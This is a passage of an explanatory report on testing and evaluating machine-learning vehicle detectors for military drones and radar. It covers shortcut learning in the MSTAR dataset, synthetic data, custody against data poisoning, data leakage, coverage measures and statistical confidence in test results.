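A model can learn the wrong thing from a dataset that meets many of these requirements. The best-studied military example is MSTAR, a public collection of synthetic aperture radar images that US defence research agencies released in the 1990s. This type of radar builds an image of the ground from echoes gathered along a flight path. In the standard test, a model learns to tell ten military vehicles apart in images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees, then has to recognise them at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99 per cent right.

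Each image shows a vehicle surrounded by grassland, which radar engineers call clutter. The grass should contain no information about whether the vehicle is a tank or a bulldozer, but researchers have reported since 2004 that it does. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2020), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested a network trained on whole images by blacking out parts of the test images. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 33 per cent without the clutter, and to 27 per cent without the vehicle. The network therefore relied on the grass almost as much as on the vehicle. Some of the fall may have come from the black areas themselves, since the training images had none.

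Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, tried to measure each region's contribution. They used the Shapley value, a way of dividing the winnings of a game fairly among players who cooperate. Here the players are the clutter (C), the target vehicle (T) and its radar shadow (S), and v is the network's score for the correct class when it sees only the listed regions:

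contribution of C = ⅓[v(C) − v(nothing)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each bracket is the gain from adding clutter to the network's existing input, and the weights average these gains over every order in which the three regions could be added. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27 to 50 per cent of the total contribution. The network with the best test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, had the highest clutter share.

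Li and colleagues also looked for the cause and found that the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the clutter's varied from class to class, in nearly the same pattern in the training and test images, so a network could use it to tell the classes apart. When they randomised the ratio, the contribution of clutter fell, but the larger networks still relied on the texture of the grass. Shaya notes that the relevant details of the collection are not public, so nobody outside the original programme can fully explain why the grass differs between vehicles. A card recording where each vehicle stood, on what date and on what kind of ground might have explained the difference.

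*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), however, reports that clutter played no role in an MSTAR network, based on heatmaps and other methods for estimating which parts of an image affect the output. That may be true of that network, but heatmaps of one network cannot establish that the dataset is free of the shortcut. Shaya cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing that also used heatmaps and found that a network relied on clutter for six of the ten classes.

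Shaya tested the dataset more directly by training new networks on images with the vehicle removed. Setting the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image to zero left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Networks trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. Networks that saw only the central area with the vehicle scored 98.5 per cent, so the 73.3 per cent isn't the ground's share of the usual 99 per cent. Because either source is enough for a high score, a network's result on the ordinary benchmark doesn't show which one it uses.

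### What happens when the background changes

Shaya then repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger radar dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. Its ordinary test draws on the same scenes as its training data, and networks that saw only the background scored 63.3 per cent there, against 2.5 per cent by chance. A harder test trains on sandstone and bare soil and then moves to factory, urban and woodland scenes:

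| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Area around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so the background had been causing errors. But this recovered only a small part of the loss, and the network that saw only the area around the vehicle also lost 64 points. One reason may be that this area still contained a lot of ground. It measured 80 × 80 pixels, while the median vehicle's bounding box was 45 × 45, or about a third of the area. The vehicle's own radar signature may also change with its surroundings. The experiment is good evidence that the shortcut exists and lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show that removing the shortcut would make the network accurate in new scenes.

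Pretraining on more radar data did not help either. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR, six points more than the network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and it scored only 16.8 per cent on whole images in new scenes. The study is a single-author preprint that tested one model of each kind with one training recipe, so the comparison between the two models is less certain than the background effect, which appeared on both datasets.

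The developers in the invented example could run a similar check with little effort. They could photograph the exercise area's dirt tracks with no vehicles on them and count the boxes the detector draws, then photograph vehicles in a meadow and count how many it misses. The card should include the results next to the note that 90 per cent of the photographs came from one site.

Shaya's other experiments are relevant to how gaps are recorded. One trained networks at some depression angles and tested them at others, always with the same number of images. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. These figures apply to radar and shouldn't be carried over to the drone's camera, but the camera's training data has a similar gap. Every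 invented photograph shows the view from directly overhead, while the circling drone views a vehicle at up to 56 degrees from vertical.

In another experiment, 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and ten did not. With a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those ten was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when none of the 40 types had images at that angle. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of the images of the ten missing types to one of the other 30, compared with the 75 per cent expected from uniform guessing. Apparently it had learned that anything seen from that angle must be one of the 30. An analyst would get a confident identification of the wrong vehicle. A card for a component that names vehicle types therefore needs image counts for each type in each condition, because the total for an angle would not show that some types were missing.

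### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are samples that come from a simulator or from altering real samples. They may be the only way to include objects that developers can't photograph, such as an enemy's newest air-defence vehicle. They can also supply scenes that would be dangerous or very expensive to stage. The Department of Defense permits synthetic data in both training sets and independent test sets, but test plans must state clearly which data are real and which are synthetic.

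The fairest way to measure how well a component trained on simulated images works on real ones is to train one model on simulated images and another on the same number of real images, then test both on the same real images. SAMPLE, a public radar dataset, makes this possible by pairing each real image with a simulated one, with 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing. But *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), which trains models to recognize the MSTAR vehicles using only simulated images, points out that SAMPLE's simulations use computer models of the same individual vehicles that the radar imaged. The simulations also include no variants within a class, whereas MSTAR has three versions of the T-72 tank.

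For an enemy vehicle, the developer might have only parade photographs and an intelligence estimate of what lies under the side panels. Good results on SAMPLE therefore probably overstate how well synthetic data will work for enemy vehicles, where armed forces need it most. Shaya also suggests using simulation to fill gaps, but cautions that simulated and measured radar images still differ and that the difference needs its own controls.

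The hypothetical developers could test their simulator on equipment they do have. Suppose a detector trained on photographs of their own army's trucks finds 90 of 100 trucks in new photographs, and one trained on rendered trucks finds 70. Training on rendered images instead of photographs lowers the detection rate for trucks by 20 percentage points. If the developers expect the same drop for an enemy launcher, that is an assumption, and it belongs in the register with the name of someone who might check it.

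Synthetic images can also introduce a shortcut. If the only rendered images are 300 of vehicles under netting, every image with the simulator's slightly too smooth grass contains a vehicle, so the detector can learn to respond to the grass. The developers should also render netting with nothing under it and, if possible, photograph some of their own vehicles under real nets. The card needs the simulator's version and settings, the source of each vehicle model, and a tag on every synthetic image. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to provide the simulator's configuration so that others can repeat the process, and to show that any gap between simulation and reality doesn't matter for safety.

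### Poisoning and custody

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training, validation or test data to make a model misbehave. An attacker with access to the invented dataset would not need to touch the drone or its code, and the altered detector might still score well on ordinary images. The Department of Defense requires survivability and lethality testing to include poisoning, and its manual also recognises that poisoning can be inadvertent. A contractor who misreads the labelling rule for a week can do similar damage.

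Testing alone may miss the damage, because testers would have to try the particular inputs it affects. A record of who has handled the data gives investigators another place to look. Cappi and colleagues recommend setting access by role, so that the engineers who design the learning algorithm can read the final dataset but not change it. Every change should be justified, logged and traceable to a named person. They also recommend protecting the files with a measure such as a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. After sending the data to a third party, they recommend checking them again.

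A hash shows only that a file has stayed the same since somebody computed the hash. If a labeller removed boxes on Monday and the data engineer computed the hashes on Friday, the hashes would not reveal the change. The developers in the example should hash the raw photographs when they come off the aircraft and keep each labeller's work as a separate version. Under the last row of their card, the data engineer can also change the dataset alone after the freeze. A second person should have to approve any change, and someone else should hold a copy of the hashes.

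### What testers may see, and how to secure it

The Department of Defense's manual goes well beyond the training images. It directs the testing organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that cover:

- the developer's computing environment and the system that tracks versions
- the training and validation datasets
- the models, including their architecture and trained parameters
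- the training methods, including the settings chosen for them
- assurance documents on safety, software, hardware and mission performance
- software emulations and the documents that define interfaces

The access must be detailed enough for testers to evaluate the developer's own performance results. Testers also need this information to write their own plans, which must explain how the test data relate to the training data, for instance in origin and in coverage of the expected conditions.

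The manual obliges the programme manager, not the vendor, to give testers access. A vendor has to hand over the data only if its contract requires it, so a programme manager who forgot to ask is still obliged to give testers access but can't make the vendor provide it. Access is easier to negotiate before the contract is signed, when several vendors may be competing, than afterwards, when the chosen vendor can charge for it or refuse. A later contract amendment also can't recover information that nobody recorded, such as which photographs the developers left out or who drew which boxes.

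Vendors can have reasonable grounds for refusing to share training data. A well-labelled dataset may be worth more than the code, and a competitor who obtained it could train a rival product. Some of the data may have come from another customer or under a licence that forbids sharing it. Some vendors will also know that close inspection could reveal embarrassing errors, which is a good reason for the government to insist on seeing the data.

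There are several ways around the conflict, and they differ in what testers can find out. The vendor could provide only the data card and a table of metadata for every image. That would reveal the missing low-band sunshine in the invented dataset, but not the dirt tracks unless somebody had thought to list them. Letting testers view the images on the vendor's premises, including a random sample that the testers choose, would reveal the tracks while the vendor keeps the files, but testers couldn't retrain the model on their own computers. The government could also collect and label the data itself and lend it to the vendor, which avoids much of the dispute but costs more and takes longer to start.

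An independent body could also hold the vendor's data under a confidentiality agreement, run the checks that testers request and report only the results. The manual provides for a "trusted agent", which the programme manager sets up with the testing organisations, but its stated job is to help develop and maintain the test datasets. If a programme wants the same agent to examine a vendor's confidential training data, the contract should explicitly assign that task, list the checks it may run, and allow it to tell the testers when a result depends on images they have not seen.

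## Building the test set and reading its scores

The invented data card lists photographs for only 2 of 12 combinations of light, altitude and view. To find out how much those gaps matter, an independent tester needs images the developers have never used, and enough of them to distinguish good performance from luck.

### Four datasets

The Department of Defense's operational testing manual divides a programme's data into four sets.

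| Dataset | Purpose | Who uses it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Developer | Real data, synthetic data or both |
| Validation | The developer checks how learning is going and adjusts settings such as the length of training | Developer | The same population as the training data |
| Test | Both sides measure the trained model | Developer and tester | Possibly the same population again |
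| Independent test | The tester judges the trained model | Tester only | Operationally realistic scenarios, with no instance in common with the other three |

The shared test set lets the developers and testers check that they are measuring the same thing. Suppose the developers get 91 per cent on it and the testers, using the same trained model, get 84 per cent. Their setups must differ, perhaps in image compression, and they can find the difference before anyone flies.

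Developers can also tune a model to the shared set without meaning to. Suppose they train 20 versions of the detector, each of which would find 80 per cent of vehicles in the long run, and score every version on the same 100 vehicles. Chance alone moves each score by about 4 points either way. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score about 87 per cent on average, which is 7 points too high, and the developers will naturally submit that version.

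Testers avoid this by withholding the independent set from the developers. The set stays useful only while the developers know nothing about it. If the testers report which images the detector missed, the developers can correct those cases, and the next score partly measures how well they did so. The manual calls for the independent set to grow so that it represents more of the operational conditions. New images also let testers replace those that are no longer secret.

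The independent set must contain both familiar and out-of-distribution inputs, and allow for spurious or erroneous ones. In the invented example, a set drawn only from the developers' June flights would not expose a detector that relies on the dirt tracks. The testers might add images of snow and netted vehicles, and frames that lost half their pixels in transmission. They should score these separately, because changing the number of snowy images could raise or lower a pooled average.

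### How leakage happens

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training, so that the test score overstates performance on new data. The manual's rule against shared instances in the training and test sets does not prevent this. Two consecutive frames from the hypothetical drone show the same truck on the same track, shifted by a few pixels. They count as different instances, so the rule allows one to be used for training and the other for testing, but a model that memorized the first could do well on the second because the frames are nearly identical.

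Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, measured the effect on VisDrone, a public collection of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. They first split the images at random, which put neighbouring frames in both the training and validation sets. A small detector trained on this split scored 38.0 on the validation images but only 29.1 on separate test images, on a standard scale from 0 to 100. They then kept all frames from each video, and from videos of similar-looking scenes, in the same set. A detector trained on this second split scored 30.6 on the validation images and 29.2 on the test images. The two detectors were about equally good, but the random split had inflated the first one's validation score.

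Validation scores can still be too high after grouping. In a second experiment, on photographs of wheat fields, the test images came from Asian sites absent from the other data. The random split gave 80.0 in validation and 61.5 on the test. The grouped split gave 70.0 and 62.5, still a gap of 7.5 points. Some of that gap probably comes from the change of region, which no split of the original photographs could reproduce.

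In a radio dataset, leakage accounted for all of the apparent skill. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) studied a model that identifies drones by their radio signals. The public dataset, DroneRF, has four independent recordings of each of two drone types, cut into many short segments. When Shulman split the segments at random between training and test sets, the model scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. When whole recordings were held out for testing, the score fell to 0.46. Segments from one recording share the same background signals and the same path from drone to receiver, so the model could recognise the recording instead of the drone.

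DroneRF also has only one recording without a drone. Splitting that recording between the training and test sets would cause leakage, so the dataset cannot support a clean test of whether the model detects drones at all. The developers in the invented example have a similar problem with locations, because one exercise area supplied 90 per cent of their photographs.

These mistakes are common. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines. Two well-known driving datasets contain the same streets in their training and test portions, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), and map-building models score much lower when researchers separate the portions by location.

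For the invented detector, the developers and testers can prevent most leakage in four steps:

1. Assign whole flights to one set before anyone extracts frames from them. Where there are enough sites, assign whole sites.
2. Keep every altered image with its original. One of the 200 darkened images in the test set would leak if its original were in the training set.
3. Search for near-duplicates across the sets. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, so this needs a perceptual hash, which gives similar values for similar images, or a vision model that measures similarity.
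4. Make the split before choosing any processing step that depends on the data, such as a brightness correction computed from all the images.

Sometimes a tester inherits a split without the flight records. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) proposes leaking images on purpose, first 10 per cent and then 20 per cent, and retraining each time. If the score rises by 5 per cent or less at either step, the original split probably already had leakage. The evidence for this method comes from one car-industry dataset, so the result is only a reason to look at the images.

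### Counting combinations

A leak-free test set can still omit conditions that matter. Testers can count these omissions using combinatorial testing, which the manual suggests. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that interactions among a small number of factors cause nearly all failures in conventional software, where the method originated. A tester can therefore count pairs or triples of factor values instead of every full combination.

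Take four factors for the invented detector: terrain (farmland, grassland, woodland), light (day, dusk), altitude (low, high) and weather (clear, hazy). Haze here means that visibility is reduced but still above the declared 5 km. Terrain forms 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of values with each of the other factors, which makes 18. The other three factors form 2 × 2 = 4 pairs with one another, three times over, which makes 12. The total is 30 pairs. The coverage of a dataset D is:

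coverage(D) = number of different valid pairs in D / number of valid pairs

Suppose the testers have photographed every combination except those in woodland. Woodland belongs to six pairs, so the test set contains 24 of the 30 pairs and its coverage is 24/30 = 80 per cent. Coverage counts only valid pairs because some pairs may be impossible. If flight rules kept the drone out of the high band in haze, the denominator would be 29.

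Coverage compares a dataset with the list of possible conditions. A tester also needs to compare the test set with the training set. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure for this, called set difference combinatorial coverage:

difference(test, training) = number of pairs in the test set but not in the training set / number of pairs in the test set

Suppose the developers have filled all their daytime gaps, including woodland, but still have no real photographs taken at dusk. The test set pairs dusk with six other values: farmland, grassland, low, high, clear and hazy. None of these six pairs appears in the training photographs, so the difference is 6/24 = 25 per cent.

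The difference depends on the order in which the two sets are compared. The training photographs contain 23 pairs, of which five involve woodland and are absent from the test set, so the difference in the other direction is 5/23, or about 22 per cent. The 25 per cent is the share of pairs in the test set that are new to the detector, while the 22 per cent is the share of pairs in its training that the test does not cover.

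### What the experiments found

In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) tried the measure on a model that decides whether a satellite image contains an aircraft. They trained the model on images of Southern California, then used it on images of Northern California. They described each image by 12 statistics, such as average redness, and divided each statistic into three ranges. Pairing every range with "plane" or "no plane" gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 pairs.

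The southern set contained 60 of these pairs and the northern set 67. Eight northern pairs (12 per cent) were missing from the south, and all of them involved planes, such as planes in images with little red. Only one southern pair (2 per cent) was missing from the north. The southern model scored about 93 per cent in the north, against a target of 98.

*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on the northern set of 10,849 images lost no performance on the southern set of 21,151. The sizes of the datasets would have suggested a loss, but the result could have been predicted from the set difference.

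Cody, Adams and colleagues then used the measure to choose extra training images. They added 146 northern images that contained missing combinations, this time of five values, and accuracy in the north rose to 96 per cent. Adding 146 random northern images raised it to 95 per cent. They then used a broader definition of a missing combination to add 157 images, and accuracy reached 97 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a random choice.

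That comparison is biased in favour of the measure. Each image added to the training set came out of the test set, so the targeted method also removed the most unusual images from its own test. The 146 images are 1.3 per cent of the northern set. If the model would have got all of them wrong, removing them could account for the one-point advantage and most of the two-point advantage. A fixed northern test set, from which neither method took images, would have shown whether the targeted method produced a better model.

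In their 2022 paper, Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors, including the digit and its region in a map of visual similarity. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network correctly read 49 per cent of the images whose pairs of factor values had all occurred in training, and 18 per cent of those with at least one pair missing. Checking for missing pairs did help identify harder images, but the network still misread about half of the rotated images with no missing pairs, although it had read 99 per cent of upright digits correctly.

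The overall percentage of test pairs missing from training, which a tester would naturally measure, was a poor guide to accuracy. It stayed between 5 and 10 per cent as the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the test, rose steadily from 4 to 28 per cent. The invented detector's 25 per cent is therefore not a forecast of its error rate.

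### What coverage cannot show

A coverage figure depends on the factors someone chose. In the digit experiment, the correlation with errors disappeared when the researchers left out the visual-similarity factor, because the other factors hardly changed with rotation. If the hypothetical testers forget wet ground, they can reach 100 per cent coverage without photographing it.

Covering all pairs is also easy, as six invented photographs demonstrate:

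| Photograph | Terrain | Light | Altitude | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farmland | Day | Low | Clear |
| 2 | Farmland | Dusk | High | Hazy |
| 3 | Grassland | Day | Low | Hazy |
| 4 | Grassland | Dusk | High | Clear |
| 5 | Woodland | Day | High | Clear |
| 6 | Woodland | Dusk | Low | Hazy |

These six cases contain all 30 pairs but only 6 of the 24 full combinations. None of them is set over farmland at dusk in the low band, so they would miss a detector failure that occurs only in those conditions.

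One photograph of a condition may also not be enough to test it. A fault in ordinary software usually appears every time the triggering inputs occur, so one test can expose it, but a learned component may succeed on one hazy image and fail on the next. Similarly, a combination that appears only once in the training data may have no influence on the model. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore propose measuring how often each combination occurs. In their pilot study with several classical learning algorithms, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always help.

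Finally, coverage measures only the inputs, not whether the outputs were right. For this reason, *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, evaluates a test suite by the failures it exposes. Testers of the invented detector can use coverage to find conditions they forgot to photograph, but they then have to count how many vehicles the detector finds in those conditions.

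### Precision and recall

A detector can make two kinds of error. It can miss a vehicle, or it can draw a box where there is none. Two scores measure them:

recall = vehicles found / all vehicles present

precision = correct boxes / all boxes drawn

Suppose a test contains 50 vehicles, and the detector finds 45 and draws 15 false boxes. Its recall is 45/50 = 90 per cent and its precision is 45/60 = 75 per cent. The developers can trade one for the other by changing the confidence threshold above which the detector draws a box. With a higher threshold, the detector might find 40 vehicles and draw 5 false boxes, for a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 89 per cent. Testers should fix the threshold before the test, at the value the drone will use. They also need a rule for how closely a box must fit a vehicle to count as correct.

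Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a bad score for a search. If 10 frames in 1,000 contain a vehicle, a detector that never draws a box has an accuracy of 99 per cent.

Precision depends on how common vehicles are, so a figure from a test set doesn't carry over to a patrol. The detector described earlier finds 93 per cent of vehicles and draws 40 false boxes an hour. If the drone passes two vehicles an hour, the operator gets about 1.9 correct boxes and 40 false ones in that time, a precision of 4 per cent. The same detector could have a precision above 90 per cent on a test set where nearly every image shows a convoy. False boxes per flight hour is more useful to the operator, as long as the testers measure it over ordinary, mostly empty ground.

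### Intervals

A recall of 90 per cent from 50 vehicles is an estimate, and another 50 vehicles would probably give a different one. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions. With p for the observed share, n for the number of independent trials and z = 1.96:

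interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 45 out of 50 vehicles, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 96 per cent. If the specification requires 90 per cent, this result doesn't establish whether the component meets it. Narrowing the interval to about 3 percentage points either side would take roughly 400 vehicles.

The confidence interval formula that many people learn first, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. For a score of 50 out of 50, it gives 100 per cent with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 93 to 100 per cent.

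The calculation is simpler when a test produces no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 1 per cent and n = 299, that chance is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. After 299 independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 trials in total to make the same claim.

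Even good components often fail such a test. A component that fails once in 200 trials on average has half the permitted failure rate, but it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A programme manager who schedules exactly 299 trials should therefore expect to need more.

### Two thousand frames that are worth 78

All these formulas assume independent trials, and video frames are not independent. If the sun is behind a vehicle in one frame, it is behind it in the next. A standard correction divides the number of frames by a factor that depends on m, the number of frames per flight, and on r, the correlation between results within a flight:

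effective number = total frames / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Suppose the testers in the invented example have 2,000 frames, 50 from each of 40 flights, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same flight. The effective number of frames is 2,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 78. At a recall of 90 per cent, assuming one vehicle per frame, the margin is about plus or minus 7 points. Treating all 2,000 frames as independent would give a margin of 1.3 points.

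Taking more frames from the same flights hardly helps. Ten times as many would raise the effective number of frames from 78 to 80. Adding another 40 flights with 50 frames each would double it to 157. Shulman found the same pattern in a simulation with artificial recordings, where the uncertainty in the properly grouped score shrank from ±13 points with 2 recordings per class to ±3 points with 32.

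Testers have to estimate the correlation between scores from the same flight using their own results, by comparing how much scores vary between flights and within them. They should also check whether the flights are independent of each other. Forty flights over one valley in one week may share the same weather and the same six trucks.

Correlation also matters when converting frame scores into mission results. A detector that finds a vehicle in 40 per cent of frames would have an over 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.6¹⁰) of finding it at least once in ten independent frames. But if the misses come from a net over the vehicle, the detector may miss it in all ten. Counting passes directly, with one result for each vehicle the drone flies over, is safer.

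### What an average hides

Suppose the invented test set has 900 clear images, on which the detector is right 98 per cent of the time, and 100 hazy ones, on which it is right 40 per cent of the time. The average is:

(900 × 98% + 100 × 40%) / 1,000 = 92.2%

An approving official who sees only the 92.2 per cent might send the drone to a hazy valley. If half the images there are hazy, the same detector's expected average is 69 per cent. Patil and colleagues use the existing term "hidden stratification" for averages that conceal failure in a small group. They add that a random split can leave a rare group out of the test data.

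The remedy is to score every important condition separately and give an interval for each. With 40 correct out of 100 hazy images, the interval is 31 to 50 per cent, if the images are independent. That is wide but still enough to rule out flying in haze. With 4 correct out of 10, the interval would be 17 to 69 per cent, and the testers could conclude little. They should therefore make hazy images a larger share of the test set than the drone will meet in use. If somebody needs an overall figure, they can then weight the separate scores by how often each condition is expected.

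Splitting the results too finely also makes chance errors more likely. If testers compute 95 per cent intervals for 20 conditions, about one interval will miss the true rate. They should choose the conditions that matter before the test and treat any surprise in the others as a reason for a new test.

### Failures too rare to observe

Showing that a system fails in fewer than 1 per cent of trials takes a few hundred trials, and each tenfold reduction in that rate takes about ten times as many. To show that the hypothetical detector misses fewer than one convoy in 1,000, testers need 2,995 independent passes without a miss. At ten passes a day, that takes 300 days, and testers would have to start again if the detector were retrained.

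The most critical systems would take impractically long to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

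Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a popular shortcut in which engineers test a program, fix each fault they find, and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, reaching the required level would mean removing 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Engineers must also assume that the trend holds far beyond anything observed.

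*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars' rate is no higher. Measuring the rate precisely could take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

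Using a larger fleet to cover the distance is a reasonable way to monitor cars already on sale, but it can't support a decision on whether to sell them. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Armed forces rarely have 100,000 aircraft of one type, and peacetime flights would not include an enemy.

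The limits are less severe for modest targets, or where tests run much faster than use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month could, in theory, be tested to their extreme standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is unlikely to be practical in all of them. The invented detector could process millions of stored images overnight, but someone would have to collect and label them, and they would still come from a limited number of flights.

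### Prior evidence and early stopping

Testers always know something about how a component was built. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* makes this point and focuses on how much test driving adds to the confidence people already had in the car.

Suppose the failure of interest is a freeze in the invented detector's software. From design reviews and bench tests, the approving official is 90 per cent sure that it freezes on at most one flight in a million. The other 10 per cent is the chance that the reviewers overlooked a fault. The drone then makes 299 flights without a freeze. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence, gives these results:

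| If the overlooked fault would freeze the software on | Chance of a fault before the flights | Chance of a fault after the flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flight in 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 flight in 10,000 | 10% | 9.7% |

The flights nearly rule out a common fault but provide almost no evidence about whether the rare one is present. If the official needs confidence about the rare fault, it has to come from the reviews, so a tester should ask what evidence supports the 90 per cent.

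Earlier trials can shorten a test when the reliability target is modest. If the same version of the detector has already made 200 relevant flights without a failure, it needs only 99 more to reach the required 299. Flights with an older version or over easier terrain count for less, and the testers should agree on how much less before they see the new results.

A sequential test also saves trials, by letting testers stop as soon as the results are clear. Suppose they want to distinguish a detector that misses 5 per cent of vehicles from one that misses 15 per cent, with about a 5 per cent chance of error either way. A test of fixed size needs roughly 90 vehicles. In a sequential test, the testers start at zero, subtract 1 for each vehicle found and add 10 for each miss. They accept the detector if the score reaches −27 or below and reject it at +27 or above. On average this takes about 50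 vehicles if the detector is good and 40 if it is bad. If the detector misses the first three vehicles, the score is +30 and the testers reject it without further trials.

The testers must set the stopping rule in advance. If they recalculate an ordinary interval after every flight and stop when they like the answer, they will accept bad detectors much more often than the stated 5 per cent. A sequential plan also doesn't reduce the number of trials without failure needed to demonstrate a low failure rate. If the plan allows no failures in 299 trials, testers can reject a component after its first failure, but they must complete all 299 trials to accept it.

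## Testing outside the envelope

A score from the independent test set applies to conditions like the ones in that set. If the invented detector finds 93 of 100 vehicles by day from the low band, testers can predict roughly how it will do on the next clear day, but very little about how it will do in snow. The declared envelope excludes "any snow cover" without describing what the detector does there.

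There is usually no requirement for performance outside the envelope, so testers can't compare a score with one as they do inside it. Their job is instead to describe whether the detector gets worse gradually or suddenly, and whether the operator would notice. The Department of Defense's manual leaves testers to choose the out-of-distribution samples for the independent test set.

### Five ways to leave the envelope

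| Departure | Invented example | What makes it hard to test |
|---|---|---|
| A factor beyond its range | Snow on the ground | Performance may hold well past the limit or collapse just beyond it |
| A new combination of familiar values | Patchy shade and a slanted view, which the data contain only separately | Each value looks normal when checked separately |
| An unknown object | A snowmobile | The training data contain no correct answer for it |
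| A degraded sensor | Water on the lens | The weather and terrain may be normal while the image is not |
| Deception by an enemy | An opponent who knows that drones are searching for vehicles and tries to mislead them | The opponent looks for weak points and can return to them |

A mission planner who checks only the declared ranges would approve a flight into a new combination of conditions. One event can also cause several departures from the envelope. For example, an early snowfall changes the ground, puts water on the lens and brings out snowmobiles.

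A failure rate measured on randomly chosen scenes may not predict how often a detector will fail when an enemy is trying to deceive it. Suppose the invented detector fails in 1 per cent of such scenes. It will fail about that often if only the weather and terrain vary, but an enemy who discovers which conditions cause the failures can try to create them every time. Testers should therefore report which weaknesses a specialist team found and how much effort the search took, and should not present the result as a probability.

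### Stepping one factor past its limit

The simplest procedure is to move one factor past its limit in steps while holding everything else as steady as possible. Plotting performance at each step gives a degradation curve.

Suppose the testers park vehicles on farmland and fly over them in daylight, in the low band, while snow melts over several days. They make 100 passes at each level of snow cover, which gives 15 minutes of video per level.

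| Ground under snow | Vehicles found, of 100 | False boxes | Share of boxes that are correct | Average confidence of the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | 10 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 90 | 12 | 88% | 0.89 |
| 25% | 81 | 17 | 83% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 46 | 31 | 60% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 22 | 44 | 33% | 0.81 |

The detector copes with light snow cover. Its performance drops most between 25 and 50 per cent cover, where it loses 35 points, and the 95 per cent intervals at those two levels (72 to 87 and 37 to 56) don't overlap. Further flights should concentrate on this range.

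Melting snow also leaves wet ground, and the developers never listed wet ground as a factor. The testers should fly over the same field when it is wet but free of snow. If the detector finds about 93 vehicles there too, the testers can rule out wetness alone as the cause. They also need a second field, because 100 passes over the same parked vehicles are far from independent.

### Standard and extended conditions in radar

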